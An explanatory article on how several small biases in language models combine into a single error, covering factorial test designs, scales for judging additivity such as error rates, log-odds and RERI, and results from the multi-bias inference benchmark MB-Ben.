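# How Several Small Model Biases Combine to Cause One Error, and How to Test for It

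## What it means for several biases to cause one error

Several small influences can together cause an AI model to give a wrong answer, even if none of them would do so alone. Research on these errors, called compound failures, is limited and recent in language model testing but much older in statistics and software engineering.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gives a plain example. Wan and Wang asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that takes an image and a text together, a question about a photograph. The model correctly answered "Black". It still answered "Black" when they blurred the photograph at the weakest of their four strengths, and when they kept the photograph sharp but swapped letters in the question for look-alike characters, as a bad scan does (an o turns into a 0, an e into a 3). When they gave it the blurred photograph and the corrupted question together, it answered "Brown".

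### The basic vocabulary

A *bias* is a model's tendency to favour a particular answer or action because of a feature that should not decide the matter. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an unwanted correlation between a feature and an answer that holds for only some data. The paper's example comes from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. When the two sentences share most of their words, the right label in the training data is usually "entailment", so models learn to favour that label whenever the words overlap. This bias favours the wrong answer for "The lawyer waited for the judge" and "The judge waited for the lawyer", which have every word in common although neither entails the other.

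A bias's *polarity* is the answer it pushes the model towards. High word overlap pushes towards "entailment", while Sun and colleagues list very low overlap as a push towards "neutral". Biases with the same polarity can reinforce each other. If their polarities differ, they can cancel, and the model then looks unbiased on an input that carries two biases.

Blur fits the definition slightly less well than word overlap does, because it may only weaken the evidence for "Black" without pushing the model towards "Brown". Either way, the model's *margin* shrinks. The margin is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, and an error occurs when it falls below zero.

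To study a bias, a tester varies the feature that triggers it. That feature is called a *factor*, and its values are its *levels*. Blur has five levels in Wan and Wang's tests (none and four strengths), but two levels, off and on, are enough for many purposes.

A *main effect* is the change in the outcome when one factor changes, averaged over the settings of the others. An *interaction* is the amount by which one factor's effect changes when another is present. NIST's *Cumulative residual standard deviation plot*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives an example with two factors and four runs. The response is 2 with both factors off, 4 with only the first on, 6 with only the second on and 8 with both on. Switching on the first factor adds 2 whether the second is on or off, so its main effect is 2. The second factor likewise adds 4 in either case, so the interaction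 is zero. If the last run had given 12 instead of 8, the first factor would have added 2 with the second off and 6 with it on, and the two would interact.

A *joint failure* is an error that the model makes when several changes occur together, even though it answers correctly under each change alone. The switch from "Black" to "Brown" is an example. A joint failure is a pattern of right and wrong answers, while an interaction is a difference between measured amounts, and either can occur without the other.

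### Five situations that look alike

Suppose a model errs on an input that carries two biases, A and B. The error alone says little about what happened.

Bias A may produce the error by itself, while bias B is present in the same input but contributes nothing. Alternatively, each bias may be enough to produce the error without the other. The most natural way to look for a cause is to remove something and see whether the error disappears, but this test fails when either bias is sufficient. If the tester removes A, the error remains because B still produces it, and A wrongly appears harmless.

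It may also be that neither bias alone reduces the margin enough to cause an error, but the two reductions together do. Alternatively, one bias may change the effect of the other. For instance, a corrupted question might have almost no effect while the photograph is sharp, but do considerable harm once blur has made the model depend more on the wording. When both biases are needed for the error, removing one misleads in the opposite direction. The tester removes A, sees the answer recover, and records A as the cause, even though removing B would have worked just as well.

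Four runs, one for each combination of A and B, distinguish some of these cases. The table shows the two-by-two design with one row for each case.

| What happened | Neither bias | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is enough alone | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Either is enough | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| The two pushes add up past the threshold | right | right | right | wrong |
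| One bias changes the effect of the other | right | right | right | wrong |

The bottom two rows are identical, and collecting more right-or-wrong answers will not distinguish them, because each answer shows only whether the margin was above or below zero, not how far it was from zero. Suppose the margin starts at 3. If each bias alone subtracts 2, the single runs end at 1 and the joint run ends at −1 with no interaction. If each bias alone subtracts only 1, the single runs end at 2 and simple addition predicts a joint margin of 1, so a joint margin of −1 would mean that the biases interacted.

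Telling whether two biases interact or their effects simply add up requires the scores behind the model's answers. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested this on vision-language models that expose their scores and found that 16.5% of the joint failures it could classify were interactions, so adding the two separate effects was enough to predict most of the others.

When the biases' effects add up, scores from runs with one bias at a time are enough to suspect an error without running the pair. For example, two biases that each use up two thirds of the margin will cause an error together. When one bias changes the other's effect, both single runs can look fine, and the problem shows up only when the biases are combined.

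The table also assumes that the correct answer is the same in all four runs. As Duan and colleagues point out, however, a paraphrase can change a question's meaning, and two edits that are harmless separately can change the right answer together. The table further assumes that the model's answers are stable enough that repeating a run would give the same result. Real results also include rows that the table leaves out. For example, a model that is wrong under A, wrong under B and right under both probably has two biases that push in opposite directions.

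The remaining situation has no row because it involves several errors, which have unrelated causes but look like a single problem from outside. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case from the spring of 2026. Users complained over several weeks that the company's coding tool had become worse, and engineers eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first, neither internal use nor the company's evaluations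 reproduced the problems.

The company had a similar problem the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how, in August and September 2025, some requests went to the wrong type of server, a faulty configuration put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug interfered with the choice of the next word. The symptoms differed by platform, and the reports "didn't point to any single cause".

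A tester who mistook such complaints for a compound failure would look for the combination of faults responsible and not find one, because no single input needs all the faults to go wrong. It is better to start by sorting the complaints by date, model and platform. But one of several unrelated faults can itself be a compound. According to Anthropic, the instruction to keep answers short, one of the three faults here, hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

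### Why testing one change at a time misses joint failures

People usually test a model for biases by introducing one, measuring the damage, removing it and moving on to the next, and research on the subject mostly follows the same pattern. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many biases in language models, including sensitivity to the order of information, anchoring on early information, framing effects and a preference for what agrees with the context. Most of the studies it cites examine one of these biases at a time. Sun and colleagues found that the vast majority of earlier benchmarks manually added only one kind of bias to the data, and that a handful covered two.

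Such a suite cannot detect joint failures. With k factors that are each off or on, there are 2^k combinations, and a suite that varies one factor at a time tests only k + 1 of them, the unchanged input and each factor by itself. For five factors that is 6 of 32 combinations, and for ten it is 11 of 1,024. Every combination the suite leaves out has at least two factors on, and joint failures can occur only in those combinations. By definition, the model passes all the single tests on an item with a joint failure, so a model with a joint failure on every item in the suite would get the same perfect result as a model with none. Adding items or repeats will not help, because the suite would still never turn on two factors at once.

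Statisticians have long warned against changing one factor at a time, with limited effect outside statistics. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, observed that it was still the most popular way to examine how a mathematical model's output depends on its inputs. The statistician George Box liked to illustrate the problem with a story about ball bearings. Engineers at the manufacturer SKF tested every combination of the old and new heat treatments and the old and new outer ring shapes. The relative lifetime was 18 with neither change, 21 with the new heat treatment alone, 23 with the new shape alone and 106 with both. People had been making such bearings for decades, and Box thought they had probably missed the improvement because they had changed one thing at a time.

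Testing one change at a time requires few runs, and when a test fails, the tester knows which change was responsible. If the tester records margins as well as answers, and if the effects add, these tests will also predict many of the joint failures. However, they cannot show whether the effects add.

Testing all the biases at once also tells the tester little. If the model makes an error, the tester can't tell which biases mattered, and a correct answer may only mean that opposing biases cancelled. Stronger perturbations don't always cause an error either. When Wan and Wang applied a light blur and a mild corruption, the model wrongly answered "Brown", but it answered the same question correctly when they applied both at full strength.

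### How an average hides a joint failure

A test suite may include combinations and still conceal what happened in them, because people usually report the result as an average. Wan and Wang show this with four requests, all of which a model answers correctly when nothing has changed. Take two models, P and Q, that behave alike under each single change and differ only when both changes are present:

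| Request | Image changed | Question changed | Both changed, model P | Both changed, model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Model Q has a joint failure and model P has none, even though every column has two right answers out of four and therefore an average accuracy of 50%. Request 1 is the only request on which the answer stays right under each single change, and Q gets it wrong when the changes are combined. Finding this failure requires following the same request across its row, and averaging down the columns discards that information.

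When there are many combinations, a low average failure rate can also hide how many questions are affected. If 100 questions are each tested under 400 combinations, and 25 of the questions fail under one combination each, the failure rate over all 40,000 runs is only about 0.06%, even though a quarter of the questions have a combination that breaks them. For the two Qwen models that Wan and Wang tested, fewer than 0.6% of the joint runs failed, but these failures fell on more than a quarter of the questions that had passed every single-change test. The failure rate over runs, weighted by how common each combination is in practice, estimates how often a random request will fail. Judging whether a question is safe because it has passed its tests requires the share of questions that fail under at least one combination.

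### The order of work

The steps in finding and repairing a compound failure depend on one another, so their order is mostly fixed. The tester first has to define what it means for two effects to add up, because biases that add exactly on one scale may not on another. The tester then chooses the biases and builds inputs that carry several of them without changing the correct answer. For two biases, four matched inputs (versions of one item that differ only in which factors are on) are enough to find a joint failure and, where the model's scores are available, to classify it. Testing more biases requires a factorial experiment. If there are too many combinations to run, the tester uses a covering array, a smaller set of tests that still includes every combination of any two factors, or of any three. After finding an error, the tester traces it to the smallest set of biases that produces it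 and estimates how often that set will occur in use. After any fix, the tester has to rerun the combined tests as well as the single ones.

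## Deciding what counts as additive

Suppose a tester runs a set of questions in four versions. The model errs on 2% of them with neither bias present, 5% with bias A, 6% with bias B and 12% with both. Whether 12% is more than the two biases should produce together depends on the rule for combining separate effects, and the usual rules give predictions from 8.9% to 15%. The result is superadditive (above the prediction) under some rules and subadditive (below it) under others, so a tester who uses either term needs to specify the scale on which the effects are added.

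Some testers skip the prediction and ask only whether the combination is worse than each bias alone. The 12% passes that test, but so would the 9% that addition gives. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines this shortcut in audits of how language models treat people who hold several identities. In its example, a model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is 5 points from the Hindu man (the diagonal of a 3-by-4 rectangle). That is farther than either identity alone, even though the effects don't interact.

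They then built 150 datasets that contained no interactions. The shortcut flagged an average of 66 of the 738 identity pairs in each dataset, while a test against the sum of the separate effects flagged an average of 0.09. The shortcut also misses real interactions, because two effects in opposite directions nearly cancel and the combined effect looks small. When Rahul and colleagues added interactions of known size, the shortcut found 32% of them even with a better significance test, and the test against the sum found 84%.

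### Four rules and their predictions

p₀ is the error rate with no bias, p_A and p_B are the error rates with only bias A and only bias B, and o = p / (1 − p) is the odds of an error.

| Rule | Formula for the joint error rate | Prediction | The observed 12% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of surviving each bias multiply | 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) / (1 − p₀) | 8.9% | superadditive |
| Error rates add | p_A + p_B − p₀ | 9% | superadditive |
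| Log-odds add | o / (1 + o), where o = o_A × o_B / o₀ | 14.1% | subadditive |
| Risks multiply | p_A × p_B / p₀ | 15% | subadditive |

*Adding error rates* assumes that each bias causes the same number of extra errors per hundred questions whether or not the other is present. Bias A adds 3 percentage points to the 2% baseline and bias B adds 4, so the predicted error rate with both is 9%. This would be exactly right if A and B caused errors on different questions and no error required both biases. With strong biases, the rule can predict an error rate above 100%.

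*Multiplying survival* treats each bias as a separate hazard. Of every 98 questions that the model gets right without bias, 95 survive A and 94 survive B. If surviving A is independent of surviving B, the share still right under both is 0.98 × (95/98) × (94/98), or 91.1%, which leaves 8.9% wrong. Pharmacologists call this rule Bliss independence, after the biologist Chester Bliss, who set it out for poisons in 1939. If one drug kills a fraction a of cells and another independently kills a fraction b, together they kill a + b − ab, where subtracting ab avoids double-counting the cells that either drug alone would have killed. When both effects are small, ab is negligible and the rule nearly matches addition, but when each drug alone kills 60%, the rule predicts 84% and addition predicts an impossible 120%. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, multiply accuracies without dividing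 by the baseline, which would count the 2% baseline error twice here and give 10.7% wrong.

The independence assumption is doubtful for language models. A question that the model only just gets right is probably vulnerable to both A and B, so the two biases will tend to cause errors on the same questions.

*Multiplying risks* assumes that each bias multiplies the error rate by a constant. Bias A multiplies it by 2.5 and B by 3, so together they multiply it by 7.5, from 2% to 15%. This rule can also give error rates above 100%, and the result depends on whether the tester counts errors or correct answers. In the same experiment, multiplying error rates gives 15%, while multiplying accuracies, which is the survival rule, gives an error rate of 8.9%.

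*Adding log-odds* assumes that each bias multiplies the odds of an error by a constant, which adds a constant to the log-odds. Bias A multiplies the odds by 2.58 and bias B by 3.13. From baseline odds of 0.0204, the predicted odds with both biases are 0.165, an error rate of 14.1%. The prediction always stays between 0% and 100%, and it is the same whether the tester counts errors or correct answers. When errors are rare, the odds nearly equal the risk, so this rule gives nearly the same prediction as multiplying risks.

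Whether two factors interact usually depends on the scale. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) point out in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the scale that adds risks, the scale that multiplies them, or both. Reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale therefore tells the reader only that both factors affect the outcome.

### The relative excess risk due to interaction

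Epidemiologists often have only ratios to work with, because many studies publish how many times more common a disease is among exposed people and leave out the underlying risks. They can still check for a departure from plain addition with the *relative excess risk due to interaction*, or RERI:

RERI = RR_AB − RR_A − RR_B + 1

Each RR is an error rate divided by the baseline rate. In the example the ratios are 6, 2.5 and 3, so the RERI is 6 − 2.5 − 3 + 1 = 1.5. A positive RERI means the combined effect on error rates is superadditive, zero means it is additive, and a negative value means it is subadditive. The RERI is measured in multiples of the baseline rate. *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* converts it to an absolute difference by multiplying it by the baseline risk. Here 1.5 × 2% is 3 percentage points, the difference between the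 12% error rate and the 9% that addition predicts.

The RERI is a poor way to compare models because it is relative to each model's baseline error rate. A second model with a RERI of only 1 but a baseline error rate of 6% would have 6 extra percentage points of error from the combination, twice as many as the model with a RERI of 1.5. Testers should also use risk ratios rather than odds ratios unless errors are rare. Even at the modest error rates in the example, odds ratios would give a RERI of almost 2.0 instead of 1.5.

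The formula also requires each factor to raise the risk. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* warns that the factors cannot be protective. If switching a feature on reduces errors, the tester should reverse its coding before calculating.

### When a change of scale removes an interaction

Suppose the tester converts the error rates to a new scale that keeps them in the same order. If 2%, 5%, 6% and 12% become 0, 3, 4 and 7, bias A adds 3 whether or not B is present, B adds 4 whether or not A is present, and the interaction disappears. This can be done for any two-by-two experiment in which each bias raises errors both with and without the other. With more levels or more biases, a single scale has to fit every combination, and such a scale may not exist.

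Changing the scale cannot make effects additive when one of them reverses direction. If bias A raises errors from 2% to 5% when B is absent but lowers them from 6% to 4% when B is present, the reversal will appear on every permitted scale. VanderWeele and Knol call this a qualitative or "crossover" interaction. Changing the scale also fails when A has an effect only when B is present, because every permitted scale assigns equal values to equal error rates and different values to different ones.

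Two biases that add exactly can still produce a reversal if the tester measures the wrong outcome. For example, a model might be grading an essay that deserves a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. One bias raises the grade by a point and another lowers it by a point. Either bias alone causes an error, but together they give the correct grade. No rescaling of the error rates can remove this reversal, even though the biases' effects on the grade add exactly.

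Coarse measurements cause a similar illusion. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a bias may seem to have no effect alone even though it has used up most of the margin between a right and a wrong answer. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists binary outcomes and scales with a floor or a ceiling among the cases where interactions can appear or vanish depending on the scaling. Rahul and colleagues found the same problem with questionnaires, where rounding the model's answers to a rating scale created interactions by itself and increased false alarms in every method they tried. Before calling an interaction irremovable, a tester should check that the measure can detect a small effect.

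### How steady pushes cause a sudden rise in errors

In psychology, Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that response probabilities are interesting only for what they reveal about an underlying quantity, so a researcher has to specify how that quantity turns into a probability before interpreting an interaction. For errors caused by biases, the natural underlying quantity is the margin, and a threshold at zero is the natural way to turn it into an error rate.

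In the threshold model, easy questions start with large margins and hard ones with small margins. Each bias subtracts a fixed amount from every margin, and the error rate is the share of questions whose margins end up below zero.

We can apply this to the example by assuming that the margins follow a bell curve and measuring them in standard deviations. An error rate of 2% then means that the average margin is 2.054 above zero. Bias A raises the error rate to 5%, which means an average of 1.645, a drop of 0.409. Bias B raises it to 6%, which means an average of 1.555, a drop of 0.499. Together they lower the average by 0.908 to 1.146, and 12.6% of questions fall below zero. This is 3.6 percentage points more than the 9% predicted by adding the two increases in error rate to the original 2%, even though the biases' effects on the margin simply add.

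This happens because of the curve's shape. Few questions start close to zero, so the first push moves few of them across zero. It also moves the middle of the curve, where questions are most concentrated, closer to zero, so the next push of the same size moves more of them across.

Adding log-odds is this same model with a slightly different curve, the logistic, which places more questions far from the average. Changing the curve alone raises the prediction from 12.6% to 14.1%. If the observed 12% comes from 500 questions, its sampling error is nearly three percentage points either way, a range that includes both predictions, so we can't tell from this experiment which curve is right. The result is consistent with two biases that add in the model's score.

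With more biases, the rise becomes abrupt. In the table below, the log-odds of an error start at −4 and each bias adds 1.

| Biases present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |

The first bias adds about 3 percentage points to the error rate, the fourth adds 23, and the eighth adds 3 again. The first two biases are superadditive in error rate, because each alone adds 2.9 points, which predicts 7.7% for the pair, and together they give 11.9%. When four biases are already present, two more look subadditive, because addition predicts 96.2% and the model reaches only 88.1%. A tester who tried the same pair of biases on easy and hard questions could report opposite interactions, even though every push was the same size in both experiments.

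Strong and weak biases can also produce similar error rates near the ends of the range. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to recommend one of two nearly identical products. GPT-4o chose a product described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers in all 144 trials, and it chose a product with a neutral added sentence about as often. They then raised the price of the favoured product until the model chose it only half the time. This took a premium of about 2% for the neutral sentence and about 13% for the best-seller claim. An opposing push of known size can thus show how far a model is from its threshold even when its scores are hidden.

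### Whether influences on language models add in log-odds

The threshold model would be only a convenient picture if the influences on a language model combined in some other way. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on this, but most measured preferences or choices rather than errors on questions with a right answer.

In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) ran the broadest test of additivity. They put irrelevant material, such as a list of ten animals, before a question, such as whether the model preferred the number 5 or 7. For each of 16 open models, they measured the log-odds of the answer on 12,000 random prompts per setting and fitted a sum in which each fragment of that material contributes a fixed amount. On prompts held out of the fit, the sum explained about 75% of the variation in the median setting, and between 54% and 93% in most of the rest. They computed the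 log-odds directly from the models' scores, which avoids sampling noise, so the unexplained quarter must come from interactions between fragments and imprecision in the fitted amounts.

To measure interactions, they allowed two animals in each of ten positions and ran all 1,024 lists, then repeated this for 16 different draws of animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, main effects explained 87.3% of the variance, and adding interactions between pairs raised the total to 96.8%. They also reworded the text around the animal lists in fifteen ways. Rewording moved the log-odds of all the lists up or down together but barely changed the animals' effects, as expected if the effects of the wording and the animals add. But these results are averages over many harmless cues. Even when main effects explain 87% of the variance, a few pairs could still interact strongly, and those are the pairs that someone testing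 for compound failures needs to find.

Two very different kinds of influence also seem to add. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer like an unpleasant character, for example a psychopath. They put up to 128 sample answers in the prompt, and at the same time they added a vector to the model's internal activations, a technique called activation steering. Their formula for the log-odds of an in-character answer is

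a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of sample answers, b sets the starting point, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The exponent makes each further sample count for less than the one before, and the formula has no term in which steering and samples multiply each other. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many samples would tip the model into character, with a correlation of 0.97. Near that point a slight change in either influence switched the behaviour abruptly, as the threshold model implies. The additive pattern broke down under very strong steering, and the formula fits averages over many questions better than it fits single ones.

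Evidence from persuasion is weaker but points the same way. Buecheler and colleagues tested three cues (popularity, expert endorsement and scarcity) in all eight on-off combinations, replacing each absent cue with a neutral sentence to keep the text the same length. They detected no interaction between the cues in GPT-4o, either in log-odds or in the price premium the cues could support. With only six pairs of products, they could not rule out moderate interactions.

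The main contrary result comes from Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They planted hints about a user's race, gender or age in a conversation and asked five models to recommend five movies. Inside the models, the signals from two hints largely added. But the recommendations shifted 28% to 38% less than the sum of the shifts under each hint alone. One reason may be that the list has only five places for both hints to influence. The study also measured the shift as a distance between movie descriptions, so it doesn't directly contradict addition in log-odds. But some of its results look like real interactions. In Llama-3-8B, hints that the user was Black instead of white raised the share of race-stereotyped movies by 26 percentage points when other hints suggested a woman, and by 10 when they suggested a man.

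Addition in log-odds is therefore a good first guess for weak cues and two-way choices. It fits the earlier finding by Duan and colleagues that most of the joint failures they could classify were additive in the margin. But none of these studies shows that it holds for an arbitrary pair of biases, so it is a default to test against.

### Which scale to report

The case for log-odds is stronger for describing what a bias does to a model. Adding effects in log-odds never gives a probability below 0% or above 100%, and the scale treats errors and correct answers symmetrically. The evidence also suggests that a cue's effect in log-odds stays roughly constant as other things change. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) add in *Propensity Inference* that a rise from 1% to 5% is a far larger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

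Log-odds are infinite when a condition produces no errors, which is common in small tests where each bias alone is harmless. The tester then needs more questions or a statistical correction. Pooling easy and hard questions can also make additive biases look subadditive. Suppose half the questions start at log-odds of −6 and half at −1, and each of two biases adds exactly 1 on every question. The pooled error rates are 13.6% with no bias, 25.3% with either one and 37.5% with both, whereas adding the pooled log-odds predicts 42.3%. The shortfall in the main example, 12% against 14.1%, could have the same cause. Where scores are available, it is safer to calculate the interaction for each question and then average.

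Error rates are the right scale for counting harm, because users experience errors, not log-odds. For example, a fix that removes bias A completely might cut the error rate from 5% to 2% on questions that carry A alone, and from 12% to 6% on questions that also carry B. Per thousand questions, it would prevent 30 errors in the first group and 60 in the second. Comparing ratios would give the first group priority instead, because the fix divides the error rate by 2.5 there and only by 2 in the second group.

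VanderWeele and Knol give a medical case with the same structure. In one study the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint effect on risk is superadditive by about 3 percentage points, but the joint risk ratio is smaller than the product of the separate risk ratios. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, but comparing risk ratios would put non-smokers' homes first. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, note that STROBE, a reporting guideline for observational studies, described a consensus favouring absolute risks for public health and clinical decisions.

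A surplus on the error-rate scale can prove that there are joint failures, meaning questions the model gets right under each bias alone but wrong under both. This requires that all four conditions use the same questions and that repeated runs give the same answers. If every question that the model gets wrong without bias stays wrong under each bias, then at most 5 + 6 − 2 = 9% of questions are wrong under A alone or B alone. The model errs on 12% under both, so at least 3% of the questions must be joint failures. Without that assumption, the limit rises from 9% to 11%, so at least 1% must still be joint failures. The surplus can't show, however, that the biases interact in the model's score.

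VanderWeele and Knol recommend checking both scales. Before running the test, the tester should decide which scale answers the question: error rates for judging harm and setting priorities, or log-odds for studying how the model responds. The report should then give all four error rates with the number of questions behind them, state the departure from addition on both scales, and name the scale whenever it uses "superadditive" or "subadditive". For the example, it would read: "With both biases the model erred on 12% of questions, 3 percentage points above the sum of the separate effects on error rates. In log-odds the joint effect was 0.19 below the sum." The combination therefore causes more errors than the single tests suggest, but the test gives no sign that either bias makes the model more sensitive to the other.

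## Choosing the biases and building inputs that carry several at once

To test whether biases combine, a tester needs inputs that carry several of them and still have one clear correct answer. The tester lists biases that the model might have, confirms that it has each one, finds which answer each one favours, combines several in one input, and checks that the correct answer has not changed. The most developed example is MB-Ben, Sun and colleagues' benchmark for natural language inference. Models score much lower on its items with five biases than on those with three, but some of the answers marked correct are doubtful, so the drop is hard to interpret.

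### Listing biases and confirming that the model has them

Published catalogues of biases are a good place to start, but they are long and their entries overlap. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) cut the list to eight before testing 45 models. They left out biases that psychologists had not reliably reproduced, that have causes that make no sense for a language model, or that are special cases of a broader bias. Overlap is the biggest problem for combined tests, because one tendency listed under two names would look like two biases acting together. Some biases also don't apply to every kind of model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) kept nine of the twelve biases in a benchmark for models that judge answers, because only those nine could affect the type of judge it was testing.

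A model may have only a weak form of a listed bias, or none. Knipper and colleagues found that average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. Adding detail to the prompt reduced availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution (explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances) by up to 8.8%. A tester should therefore confirm each bias in prompts about as detailed as those that will combine the biases.

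### Measuring which answer a bias favours

The direction of a bias can differ between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that only three of five models preferred longer answers when grading, although many researchers expect this preference. Claude preferred the shorter answer, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. If a tester assumes that length bias and another bias favour the same answer, an input that combines them could make the two reinforce each other in one model and cancel out in another.

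Sun and colleagues measured polarity on GPT-5.1. For most features, they drew 3,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, a large collection of labelled pairs. All of the pairs had the feature, and equal numbers were labelled "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". If the feature had no effect, GPT-5.1 should have given each answer about a third of the time. For the two occupation features, they constructed the pairs themselves because such pairs are hard to find automatically.

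| Feature of the sentence pair | "Entailment" | "Neutral" | "Contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence more than five words shorter | 39.4% | 25.2% | 35.4% |
| Speculative word, such as "might" | 39.5% | 25.8% | 34.7% |
| High word overlap | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
| High similarity in meaning | 40.7% | 24.0% | 35.2% |
| Man in a male-dominated occupation | 58.9% | 6.3% | 34.8% |
| Low word overlap | 31.6% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
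| Low similarity in meaning | 24.7% | 44.0% | 31.3% |
| Man in a female-dominated occupation | 36.0% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

With 3,000 pairs, sampling error is less than two percentage points either way, so none of these shifts is likely to be chance. But the test has no control group of pairs without the feature. GPT-5.1 might answer "neutral" too rarely on MNLI in general, which would make harmless features look biased towards "entailment". High and low similarity give very different results, so similarity clearly matters. The evidence for short sentences and speculative words is weaker, because their rows are almost identical and the test includes no opposite feature to compare them with.

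An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025), made that comparison for length on GPT-4o. The model answered "entailment" for 43.7% of pairs with a shorter second sentence and 31.4% of pairs with a longer one, where it leaned towards "neutral". A longer second sentence is no longer listed among the biases that survive in GPT-5.1, which is a good reason to repeat the test for each new model.

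A wrong answer is evidence of a bias only if it is the answer that the bias favours. Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, give the example of "The nurse is playing tennis" followed by "The woman is playing tennis". The correct answer is "neutral", but a model that assumes nurses are women will answer "entailment". If it answers "contradiction", it is also wrong, but not because of the stereotype. To check that this distinction matters, they trained models on data with a fixed number of wrong labels and varied the share of those labels that followed the stereotype. A score that counted only the errors that the stereotype predicts had a correlation of 0.999 with that share in English. A score that counted every answer other than "neutral" had a correlation of −0.26.

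The same check works outside inference tasks. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, patients suggested a wrong diagnosis to six older models. Between 46.7% and 81.0% of the models' errors matched the patient's suggestion, compared with the third expected if the errors were random.

### Putting five biases into one item

Sun and colleagues chose the first five features in the table, all of which favour "entailment". They wrote templates because few pairs in existing datasets have more than two of these features, and most of those that do are real entailments. In one item, the premise is that Alex, a constable, patrols the whole city every day to document its architecture and road layouts. The second sentence, called the hypothesis, is "He probably patrols the entire city to document notable architectural features."

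The template supplies the male-dominated occupation and the speculative word. The other features come from a pair of verb phrases. The second phrase is a shortened version of the first, so the sentences overlap heavily and the hypothesis is shorter. GPT-4o wrote 200 of these pairs. The first phrase entails the second in half of them and contradicts it in the other half. Three of the researchers checked every pair, and a program then kept only the finished items that met the thresholds for all five features.

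For entailment and contradiction items, the premise also calls the person "he", as in "Morgan is a plumber. He builds furniture". For neutral items, the researchers used the phrases that normally give entailment but removed "he" from the premise. They reasoned that a constable called Alex could be a woman, in which case the premise would not support a claim about a man.

The first set has 6,000 items, 2,000 for each label, and each item carries all five biases. In a second set of 6,000, each item carries three of the five, chosen at random. The five-bias set is less varied than its size suggests, because each contradiction phrase pair appears in about 20 items and each entailment pair in about 40. One badly written pair can therefore cause dozens of errors.

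### How models scored

Every model that Sun and colleagues tested did worse with five biases than with three. Scores for the four models that they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning were:

| Model | Three biases | Five biases | Three biases, with reasoning | Five biases, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% | 53.2% | 71.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 56.2% |
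| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 55.8% | 87.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 61.1% | 82.3% | 63.4% |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by 17 percentage points with three biases but by about one point with five. The numbers warrant some caution because the paper also reports 68.6% for Qwen3-235B with three biases and no reasoning, nearly ten points above the figure here.

A model that always answered "entailment" would score 33.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored only slightly higher on the five-bias set, at 34.2%. As expected, all four models in the table made more errors on neutral and contradiction items than on entailment items. This matters because Sun and colleagues measured polarity only on GPT-5.1 and assumed that it would carry over to other models.

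Four existing debiasing methods helped only a little. The best of them raised the five-bias score from 53.2% to 54.8% for Qwen3-235B, from 46.7% to 52.2% for Gemma3-27B and from 34.2% to 41.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma, three solved examples in the prompt raised the score to 59.6%, and no method did better.

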